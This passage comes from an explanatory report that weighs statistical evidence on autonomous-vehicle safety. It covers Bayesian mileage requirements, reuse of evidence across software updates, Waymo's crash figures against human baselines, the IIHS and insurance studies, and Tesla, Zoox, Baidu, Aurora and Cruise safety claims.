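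With that 90% confidence, the car needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that it is no worse than the average human driver. With only 10% confidence, it needs 476 million. So strong engineering evidence can greatly reduce the driving needed, but somebody has to justify the 90%, and the company that wants to launch the car has an interest in a high number.

A death also adds more to the required mileage under this method. With one death on record, the car needs 3.9 billion miles to show a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion for an assessor who starts with no particular opinion. The method's advantage came from the initial belief that the car was extremely safe, and an extremely safe car would be very unlikely to kill anyone in that distance.

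### Whether old software's miles count for new software

Companies update their cars while they are still counting the miles. Standard statistical methods assume that the failure rate will stay the same as in the recorded miles, so strictly speaking the count should restart with every update. But Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) point out in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that testing each new version from scratch seems unaffordable.

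Waymo pools the crashes and miles of all versions of its system. It argues that dividing the data would reduce statistical power, that recent miles dominate the total anyway because the fleet has grown so fast, and that researchers who study automatic emergency braking routinely pool systems from several manufacturers. These are good reasons to pool when estimating whether the fleet has hurt fewer people than human drivers would have, but weaker ones when judging whether last week's release is safe. Waymo says it assesses the safety of each release separately, with tests beforehand.

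Pooling data from different software versions can hide a drop in safety. In an invented example, a fleet has driven 200 million miles with 60 airbag crashes, or 0.3 per million miles. An update then doubles the rate, and the new version has three crashes in its first 5 million miles. The pooled rate rises only from 0.30 to 0.31. The new version's record alone is weak evidence of a problem, because the old version would have had three or more crashes in that distance about 19% of the time. Yet if the human rate is 1.6 per million miles, human drivers would be expected to have eight crashes, and three is significantly fewer. After 5 million miles, the company could show that its new software is better than human drivers, but not that it is worse than the old version.

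*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that testing supports a reliability claim only if the tests used the same version of the software that the claim covers. For parts that rely on machine learning, data from earlier versions are probably unusable because engineers can't explain how the models work. Engineers can often show that a change to conventional code left the rest unaffected, but this is hard to show for a retrained neural network.

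An assessor cannot simply treat a system's record before a software update as a safe underestimate of its reliability afterwards, even if the update is certain to be an improvement. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that taking what is known about the old system as the starting belief about the new one gives a result that is too optimistic.

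Suppose the old software had a 50% chance of being flawless and a 50% chance of failing on one trip in 100. After an update, the new software has a 50% chance of being flawless and a 50% chance of failing on one trip in 1,000, so it is never worse. It then completes 500 trips without a failure. An assessor who starts from the old software's odds will be almost sure that the new software is flawless, since a failure rate of one in 100 would very probably have shown up, and will expect about one failure in 15,000 trips. But a failure rate of one in 1,000 could easily have stayed hidden for 500 trips, so the correct estimate is about one failure in 2,600 trips.

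A less extreme approach is to give the old miles partial credit. Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose old version drove 69 million miles without a death, enough to show that it was no worse than human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old, all of those miles count and the new version needs no more. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version has to drive about 19 million miles of its own without a death. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than the old version did, because the strong engineering evidence was about the old version. Pooling the miles without a discount therefore assumes certainty that the new version is no worse.

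With this method, beyond a certain point, more clean miles by the old version reduce confidence in the new one, because the safer the old version was, the more likely it is that the update made things worse. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues show that this problem disappears if the assessor can argue that the new version is probably no worse, however safe the old one was. That argument is reasonable when the update only adds an independent safety monitor that can stop the car, but it is much harder to make for a retrained driving model.

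Evidence of a car's safety can lose most of its value even when only the season changes. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a car that moves from winter to summer driving, with an assessor who is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones.

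Companies can also limit the harm from a bad update while there is still little evidence about its safety. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a method for staged deployment, in which a company restricts driving at first and expands it as safe miles accumulate, so that fewer people are exposed if the update turns out to be dangerous.

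## What Waymo's crash record shows

Nearly all the evidence on how often driverless cars crash is about Waymo, because other companies release little or no mileage data. As of late November 2026, Waymo's latest figures, announced on September 24, cover 271.3 million rider-only miles in five metropolitan areas through June.

### Waymo's own figures

The table gives crashes per million miles, with Waymo's rate first and the human baseline second.

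| Area | Miles (millions) | Serious injury or death | Any injury | Airbag deployment in any vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 271.3 | 0.01 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 3.77 | 0.29 / 1.61 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 / 0.10 | 0.56 / 1.95 | 0.30 / 1.32 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 0.67 / 6.71 | 0.32 / 1.93 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.00 / 0.15 | 0.86 / 2.49 | 0.28 / 1.23 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.00 / 0.17 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 0.24 / 2.32 |
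| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.00 / 0.22 | 0.81 / 6.44 | 0.23 / 2.77 |

Overall, Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone. Waymo also puts the injury result as 841 fewer crashes, which is the gap between the two rates multiplied by the miles:

(3.77 − 0.67) × 271.3 = 841

Waymo announced this as "at least 841 people" who avoided injury, assuming each avoided crash would have hurt at least one person. The assumption is fair, but "at least" is too strong because 841 is an estimate. Without the correction for crashes that human drivers don't report, the baseline would be about 2.56 and the difference about 510 crashes.

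The published percentages imply that Waymo had three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small count, but even the upper limit of its exact Poisson interval, about nine crashes, is 85% below the human figure.

Waymo's injury crash rate is similar across cities, but the human baseline ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This is why Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and only 71% in Phoenix, even though its cars have slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco. Each city's percentage depends heavily on how accurately Waymo has estimated the human rate there.

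After about 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 83% fewer with airbag deployments and 82% fewer with any injury. The fleet has since driven another 100 million miles, and the figures have barely changed.

Waymo's website also compared police-reported crashes until June 2025. Its release notes explained that California's police data miss many crashes that only damage property (Waymo, 2025). The reason is sound, but Waymo's advantage was smaller on that measure. According to Jang, a 2024 study by Waymo's researchers, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, but only 55% fewer police-reported ones. The police-reported results are still in Waymo's public data files.

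### Which crashes the cars avoid

Waymo also sorts its injury crashes by type. For each of the main types, the table compares Waymo's number of crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
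| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Intersection crashes account for 389 of the 841 crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided. Front-to-rear crashes fell much less and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes.

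Waymo's reduction in crashes is probably larger at intersections than in front-to-rear collisions because a careful driver can respond to other people's mistakes at an intersection but can do very little about the car behind. In a typical two-car collision, one driver makes the decisive error, so a car that never made mistakes but also never reacted to anyone else's would avoid roughly half of its crashes. Waymo's 48% reduction in front-to-rear crashes is almost exactly that. Its 96% reduction at intersections is far larger, so its cars must also be avoiding drivers who run red lights or turn in front of them.

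Other evidence fits this explanation. Jang found that in fairly serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front 0.12 times for every time they were hit from behind (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). The ratio for human drivers is 1, because every such crash has one striking and one struck vehicle. If Jang's ratio held for Waymo's 88 front-to-rear crashes, its cars would have hit the vehicle in front in about nine and been hit from behind in about 79. Human drivers would have had about 85 of each.

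Waymo's cars almost never rear-end other vehicles, but people rear-end them nearly as often as they rear-end each other. If driverless cars caused many of these collisions by braking abruptly, as critics sometimes suspect, Waymo's cars would be hit from behind more often than human drivers are, and these figures don't show that.

The airbag data also fit a pattern of other cars hitting Waymos from behind. Compared with human drivers, Waymo has 82% fewer crashes per mile that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 95% fewer that set off an airbag in its own vehicle (0.05 per million miles against 1.06). A car that hits a Waymo from behind takes the impact at its front, where its airbags are most likely to respond, while the Waymo's may not go off. According to Waymo, automatic emergency braking halves the rate at which human-driven cars hit the car in front. If that holds, Waymo's most common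 kind of injury crash, being hit from behind, should become rarer as people replace older cars with ones that have automatic braking.

The peer-reviewed version of this analysis is older and covers fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) used 56.7 million miles through January 2025. It found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%, and 91% fewer airbag crashes there. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven crash types studied. That is less reassuring for rare types, because a few crashes can't show a significant difference in either direction. Even in the June 2026 data, Waymo had nine head-on crashes with airbag deployments where human drivers would have had 13, a difference too small to show which is safer.

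Jang compared the mix of crash types in federal reports from all driverless companies with the mix in a national sample of police reports, both for 2021 to 2024. This comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on Waymo's mileage or on a human crash rate. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 19% to 56%. The comparison doesn't show how often the cars crash, but a type of crash can only shrink as a share of the total if it falls by more than the total does. The results are therefore consistent with the large reductions that Waymo reports at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes.

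Jang used a language model to sort the crashes, and it got the type right only 74% of the time where the federal forms allowed a check. For single-vehicle crashes, correcting the errors makes the difference larger. Jang couldn't check the turning crashes directly, but the model would have had to miss more than half of them to explain the gap. Companies write the crash descriptions themselves, and this affected the model. It identified seven of the 26 crashes in which the form's damage record pointed to the driverless car as the striking vehicle. Jang therefore took the rear-end ratio from the damage records instead of the companies' accounts.

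### Insurance claims

Swiss Re and Waymo have also compared Waymo with human drivers by counting third-party liability claims, which other people make against a driver's insurance. An insurer generally pays these claims only if its own customer was at fault. In the first study, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims.

The second study covered 25.3 million miles and also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports nine property damage claims and two injury claims. Waymo's rate of property damage claims was 88% below the rate for all human-driven cars and 86% below the rate for newer ones. For injury claims, the reductions were 92% and 90%. The reductions relative to all human-driven cars imply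 that human drivers would have had about 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance.

Two injury claims is a small number, and its uncertainty interval extends to about seven. Seven claims would still be roughly 70% below the human baseline for all cars and 64% below the baseline for newer cars. The main weakness is that the human baseline comes from private insurance records, so outsiders can't reproduce it as they can Waymo's crash figures.

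### The IIHS study

The best check from outside the company is IIHS's *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which avoided most of Waymo's choices about method. It screened the driverless reports one by one instead of correcting the human figures for unreported crashes or reweighting them to particular streets.

The analysis started with 1,692 reports that driverless-car companies filed with the federal government for July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 incidents. Of these, 239 were excluded because they took place off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. Another two had no usable description, which left 736.

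The three researchers read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about the same incident if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name. Two of them had to agree, and they discussed the cases where no two did. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. To avoid favouring the companies, they counted every maybe as a yes. Of the resulting 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo, and in 64 of those the car had no human driver.

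This judgement is subjective, but some evidence supports it. The federal reports mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes that the researchers judged reportable, 42% of those they judged possibly reportable and 16% of the rest. Teoh and colleagues infer that they probably included more Waymo crashes than the police heard about.

Waymo had 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same four areas had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The study's method and human baseline are independent of Waymo, but it relies on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash descriptions.

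| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

The Austin figure rests on two crashes in 555,000 miles, and one fewer would have made Waymo 48% better than human drivers. Waymo's own data for Austin now cover 21 million miles and show 84% fewer injury crashes.

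The types of crash broadly match Waymo's account. Its cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, and other drivers ran into them 40% less often, although the interval for the 40% figure includes no difference. Crashes with cyclists were the exception. Waymo had three, a rate 19% above the human rate, but the interval runs from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo's later figure of 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes is better evidence because it is based on five times the mileage.

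### Why San Francisco comes out at 35% or 90%

IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer. The two figures are not directly comparable because they cover different crashes and use different human drivers as the baseline.

| Source and outcome | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, all police-reportable crashes, through 2024 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
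| IIHS, injury crashes, through 2024 | 0.31 | 1.28 | −76% |
| Waymo, injury crashes, through June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |

Most of the gap disappears when only injury crashes are counted on both sides. The 35% includes crashes that only damaged property, which California's police records often miss. In the IIHS data, 53% of the human crashes in the San Francisco area involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, probably because many minor crashes are missing from the San Francisco records. Waymo's minor crashes are all recorded.

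If injuries made up the same share of crashes in San Francisco as in Phoenix, the human crash rate there would be about 4.4 per million miles instead of 2.40, and Waymo's rate would be about 64% lower than the human rate instead of 35%. This adjustment is rough because Arizona has a lower damage threshold for reporting, so it records more minor crashes than California would even with perfect compliance.

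The remaining difference, between 76% and 90%, comes mainly from the human baseline. Waymo's baseline crash rate is about five times the rate in the IIHS study, and three differences explain nearly all of that gap. IIHS used the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars in those years drove roughly within San Francisco itself. In 2022 the rate of police-reported crashes on San Francisco's ordinary streets was about 2.4 times the IIHS figure for the region. Weighting the city's streets by where Waymo drives raises the rate by a factor of about 1.4, and correcting for unreported injury crashes raises it by about 1.5, for a combined factor of about five.

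Although Teoh and colleagues defend the regional baseline as reasonable and easy to define, matching the streets is better because the cars drove mostly in the densest part of the region. The 35% estimate therefore understates how much safer Waymo's cars are in San Francisco. The 90% estimate depends on two adjustments that Waymo's researchers chose. Both are right in principle, but one, the national underreporting figure, may not fit the city. The 76% estimate needs neither adjustment, but it rests on only five Waymo crashes, and its interval includes reductions as small as about 43%.

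### Deaths, fast roads and snow

Waymo's cars still have not driven enough miles for deaths to be reported separately. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving any driverless company's cars in the federal reports through 2024. This is weak evidence of safety, because human drivers in the same areas were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counting a crash once for each vehicle involved. At that rate, they would have been in only about one over Waymo's 50 million miles.

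At the same rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo counted three crashes with a death or serious injury, so at most three of its crashes were fatal, apart from any for which it hadn't yet obtained a police report. If all three were fatal, luck could still plausibly explain the difference, since a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time.

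A fatal crash in Dallas on August 7, 2026 illustrates how these cases can arise. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that, according to police, a car hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. The death isn't in Waymo's figures because it happened after June and Dallas isn't one of the five areas. The company's comparison also leaves out Houston and Nashville, where it carries passengers too.

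Waymo's other argument about deaths is based on simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging, but the company ran the test itself, and the reconstructions include only crashes that human drivers had, not new ones that the software might cause.

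Waymo's crash record also provides little evidence about its safety on fast roads. The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles and where 22% of the human crashes in the IIHS data happened. Waymo's driving on other roads has also been mostly slow. Nearly half of its 64 crashes in that study were on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. None was on a road with a limit above 45 mph, where about a fifth of human crashes happened. Crashes at higher speeds are deadlier, so a low rate of serious injury on city streets may not carry over to highways.

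There is also no evidence about snow. That could change, because Waymo said in July 2026 that it was preparing to run cars without a human driver in Denver. Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

### Empty cars

Waymo's cars are often empty, so fewer people are at risk when they crash. In 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo had no one in it. Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

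Empty cars do lower Waymo's injury rate. In Jang's sample of fairly serious driverless crashes, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty driverless car, 44% of those with people inside, and 28% overall. If every Waymo crash had hurt people as often as the crashes with people inside, Waymo's injury rate would be 0.67 × 44/28, or about 1.05 per million miles, which is still 72% below the human baseline. Empty cars therefore account for about ten percentage points of the 82% reduction.

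Waymo considers having fewer people at risk a benefit, and Teoh and colleagues partly agree. But they note that robotaxis could reduce or reverse that benefit by adding traffic. A robotaxi drives empty miles before and after trips, unlike a car that someone drives to dinner and parks.

If half of Waymo's miles are empty, it drives two miles for every mile it carries a passenger, so it has about 1.34 injury crashes per million passenger-carrying miles, 64% below the human rate of 3.77. Waymo says its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause more crashes overall, but that threshold is too low. At 18% of the human injury-crash rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced to cause more injury crashes overall.

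### Fault

Waymo counts every crash in which something touches its car, whoever caused it. According to Waymo, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian pushing a cart across the street in July 2026, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reported that a woman was in critical condition. Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury in the whole sequence of collisions, so this one will count as a serious-injury crash if police also record a serious injury.

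The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's federal report on a similar case in Atlanta in October. A speeding car hit an SUV, continued across the road and struck a Waymo that had stopped to let it pass. Two people in the speeding car reported serious injuries.

Counting all crashes, whoever was at fault, is fair because the human baseline does the same. The total includes any crashes that driverless cars may cause but for which the law blames someone else, for example by stopping unexpectedly in the road. Waymo declines to publish its own view of who was at fault, saying that fault is a legal question, and points to the insurance studies instead.

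Teoh and colleagues tried to judge responsibility, and considered the Waymo the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in another five. If every human crash has one main contributor and involves about 1.8 vehicles, the average human driver is the main contributor in a little over two crashes per million miles. Counting all ten crashes, Waymo's rate is 0.2 per million miles, about 90% lower. This estimate is rough and relies on Waymo's accounts of its own crashes, but it is close to the reductions in the insurance studies.

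### Remote assistance

When a Waymo car meets something it can't interpret, it can ask a person in a remote centre for information. Some critics conclude that the cars aren't really autonomous, so their record can't show that a machine drives better than a person. Waymo replies that remote assistance has always been part of the design, and that an outside audit found its programme in line with industry practice.

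The objection matters little to someone deciding whether to allow the cars on the road, because the crash rate covers the whole service the public would get, including its remote staff. It matters more for predicting crashes if the service changes. If Waymo cut the number of remote staff per car, for example, its past crash rate would predict its future rate less reliably.

The federal data don't show how much the remote staff contribute. Waymo's reports list no driver, and the reporting form doesn't distinguish a person who gives the car information from one who steers it. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to separate the two and to require every company to report its mileage by month and place.

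## Why Tesla's and other fleets' figures are harder to read

The Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so the public can't calculate crash rates for most fleets other than Waymo's. The federal crash file has a "mileage" column, but *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) makes clear that this is only the mileage of the car that crashed. Tesla had filed more reports than any other company in the paper's 2,703 records, which is unsurprising because it has over three million cars on US roads.

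Crash counts are hard to interpret without the number of miles driven. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reports that Tesla's driver assistance was involved in 236 crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. Early in the year, Tesla owners were already driving more than 20 million miles a day with the company's most advanced system. At that pace, four fatal crashes in a month would be about 0.6 per 100 million miles, against 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for all US traffic. The comparison proves little either way, because one figure counts fatal crashes and the other counts deaths, and July was the worst month on record.

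### Tesla's claims for Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system despite its name. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, reports that by November 2026 Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. The table shows Tesla's figures from early 2026, when the ratio was about eight. The first two rows come from Teslarati and the others from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

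| Who is driving | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 5.3 million | 0.19 |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2.18 million | 0.46 |
| Tesla driven by hand, without them | 855,000 | 1.17 |
| US average | 660,000 | 1.52 |

Even without FSD, Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, have 3.3 times fewer major collisions per mile than the US average. FSD accounts for at most the remaining factor of 2.4, a 59% reduction. Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one, yet its headline figure uses the US average.

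The US average is a poor match for several reasons, the first being that it includes less severe crashes. Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off airbags or similar restraints. For the rest of the country, it counts every vehicle in a police-reported crash from which at least one passenger vehicle was towed, including a car that drove away with a dented bumper. Waymo's human baseline for crashes on city streets that set off a car's own airbags is 1.06 per million miles. Tesla's US average is higher, at 1.52, even though it includes freeways, where crashes are rarer. So it almost certainly includes many crashes that Tesla would not call major if they happened to its own cars.

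Koopman also points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average US car is more than 12 years old, which means many cars lack the safety features of a new Tesla. Koopman calls Tesla's November 2025 report "marketing puffery".

Tesla separates highways from other roads, but the government databases it uses don't have a matching split. Tesla therefore applied the ratio between highway and non-highway collision rates in manually driven Teslas to the national figure. It estimated the national rate of minor collisions in the same way. If Tesla owners differ from other drivers in where or how they crash, both estimates will be wrong.

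### How road mix creates an advantage

In November 2025, Tesla reported 5.1 million miles per major collision with FSD on all roads, and 2.9 million on non-highway roads, where 36% of FSD miles were driven. Those figures imply about 8.9 million miles per major collision on highways, so major collisions with FSD were about three times as frequent per mile on other roads.

Suppose that a driver assistance system and ordinary drivers are equally safe. Both have 0.5 collisions per million miles on highways and 1.5 on other roads. The system does 64% of its miles on highways, and ordinary drivers do 30%. Then:

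system: 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 1.5 = 0.86 collisions per million miles

ordinary drivers: 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 1.5 = 1.20 collisions per million miles

The system appears to have 28% fewer collisions than people, though it is no safer on either kind of road. Even if it were 20% more dangerous than people on both, it would still appear 14% safer.

Road mix can't explain all of Tesla's advantage, since it accounts for a factor of only 1.4 in this example. Within individual road classes, Tesla's *Article 39* evidence, which supports its requests for regulatory exemptions, gives 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in hand-driven Teslas with active safety features. In Europe from April to July 2026, according to EVWire, FSD had no collisions in 26 million highway miles, while hand-driven Teslas had 88 in 267 million. At the hand-driven rate, one would expect between eight and nine collisions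 in FSD's miles, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck.

Tesla's figures are hard to compare with human driving partly because drivers choose when to use FSD. Someone who turns it off when heavy rain starts, or before a confusing junction, drives the hardest miles by hand, and any crash there counts against human driving. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* says that Tesla does count a crash against FSD if the driver switched it off just before impact, but that rule doesn't cover a driver who took over a mile earlier. Adjusting for these choices would require data on weather, traffic and time of day for both groups of miles, which Tesla has and outsiders don't.

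Road mix can also make Tesla's figures look worse. Motorhead counts 950 driver assistance crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026, 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, while FSD mileage was on course to grow about 2.4 times over the year. But the share of FSD miles driven on non-highway roads rose from 36% to 42%. At the rates implied by Tesla's 2025 figures, that shift would raise collisions per mile by about 7% with no change in the software. These numbers don't establish the claim in Motorhead's headline that FSD has become less safe than humans.

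Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has published studies of Tesla's older Autopilot system, says that FSD seems to perform fairly well "on the surface", but he distrusts the figures because of Tesla's "past deceptions" (*Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*). The most defensible reading is that attentive drivers using FSD probably crash no more often than similar drivers without it, and perhaps less often, though how much less is unknown.

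### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a human safety monitor. The company reported 14 crashes in the first eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Analysts estimated, partly from what Tesla had told investors, that the cars had driven 800,000 miles, or about 57,000 miles per crash.

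Fortune (2026) put the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at eight times the human rate, and EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) put it at four to nearly nine times. The multiple depends almost entirely on the human baseline.

| Human baseline | Crashes expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 crashes relative to that |
|---|---|---|
| One police-reported crash per 500,000 miles | 1.6 | 8.8 times |
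| Police-reported crashed vehicles, 3.3 per million miles | 2.6 | 5.3 times |
| Tesla's benchmark, one minor collision per 229,000 miles | 3.5 | 4 times |
| All crashed vehicles, with NHTSA's correction for underreporting | 7.1 | 2 times |
| All crashed vehicles, with the correction from in-car cameras | 15.8 | 0.9 times |

The first row is wrong because it counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles. The second row uses the right unit but leaves out minor crashes not reported to police, some of which Tesla must report. The last two rows favour Tesla because they include scrapes too small for the federal reporting threshold. The true multiple is probably between two and five, for cars that had a human aboard to prevent crashes. That is a poor result, but 14 crashes and an estimated mileage are too little data for a more precise figure.

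Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. In July its AI chief claimed "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 miles without one (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). "Notable" is Tesla's own word, and even no crashes at all over that distance would rule out only rates above about eight crashes per million miles.

Tesla's unsupervised mileage has since grown quickly. Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, reported in early September that it had reached 1 million miles, and Motorhead puts the total at nearly 2 million by the end of that month. Tesla now publishes weekly figures, which the community project Robotaxi Tracker collects. In the week to October 18, the cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a monitor. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, declared victory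 over Waymo because it had averaged 406,000 miles a week there. But Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, notes that Waymo's figure was an average for April to June, and that Waymo drove seven times as far as Tesla nationally.

Through September, Tesla had reported 43 robotaxi crashes, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The crashes without a monitor occurred at a rate of about 12 per million miles. Many were trivial or someone else's fault. In the two June reports that EVWire describes, for example, another driver caused the collision while the Tesla was stationary. Tesla's figures include such crashes, as Waymo's do.

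Tesla's first safety report on its driverless fleet focused on serious crashes. According to *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a brief by the Chinese news site DoNews, the report covered 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) to October 18 and claimed no injuries or airbag deployments. Human drivers would have been expected to have nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over that distance. The injury claim conflicts with Tesla's federal filings, in which Motorhead found a driverless crash by September that put someone in hospital. Even so, one injury crash against nine expected would be a large difference, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 2% chance of having no airbag deployments.

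These results are encouraging but weaker than they appear. The robotaxis had not been running all night, so a baseline crash rate that includes those hours is too high for them. Tesla also chose the baseline, and outsiders haven't yet examined it as they have Waymo's. On December 2, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, found it unclear whether the total included supervised driving. If it did, dividing the driverless crashes by that total could make the crash rate look several times lower than it is.

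Remote drivers complicate the record further. In five of Tesla's 43 crashes, a remote operator was steering the car, yet Tesla reported its automated system as engaged each time. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon. Crash reports include only collisions, so the observation by Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, that every remote takeover in Tesla's reports ended in a collision doesn't show how often takeovers fail. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many ended safely.

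### Zoox, Baidu and driverless trucks

Zoox files crash reports but publishes too little mileage data to calculate a reliable crash rate. A comparison by the blogger dreeves covers Tesla, Waymo and Zoox from June 2025 to January 2026. It has to use low and high guesses for the miles driven, and it gives separate results for all incidents, incidents in which the car was moving, and incidents weighted by fault.

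Baidu, the Chinese company that runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, said in late 2025 that its driverless cars averaged one airbag deployment in roughly 10 million kilometres, or about 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.29 counting airbags in any vehicle and 0.05 counting only those in its own cars. Baidu's rate is therefore either well below Waymo's or about three times as high, depending on whose airbags it counted. Differences between Chinese and American traffic add to the uncertainty, and outsiders can't check the claim because there is no public file like NHTSA's.

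Aurora, which runs driverless trucks on Texas freeways, said in early 2026 that the trucks had driven more than 250,000 miles without a collision attributable to its system. By the 3/n rule, even zero collisions over that distance would rule out only rates above 12 per million miles, several times the national rate of police-reported crashes for all vehicles. Aurora's count also leaves out crashes it blames on others. For much of that time, an observer sat in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, although Aurora said the observer did not drive.

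### Cruise's comparison, and why records don't transfer

In April 2023, after its first million driverless miles, Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, claimed 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in similar conditions, 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury, and 92% fewer in which its car was the main contributor. That September it raised the first figure to 65%, using a new baseline from a study it did with university researchers, which covered 5.6 million miles driven by San Francisco ride-hail drivers.

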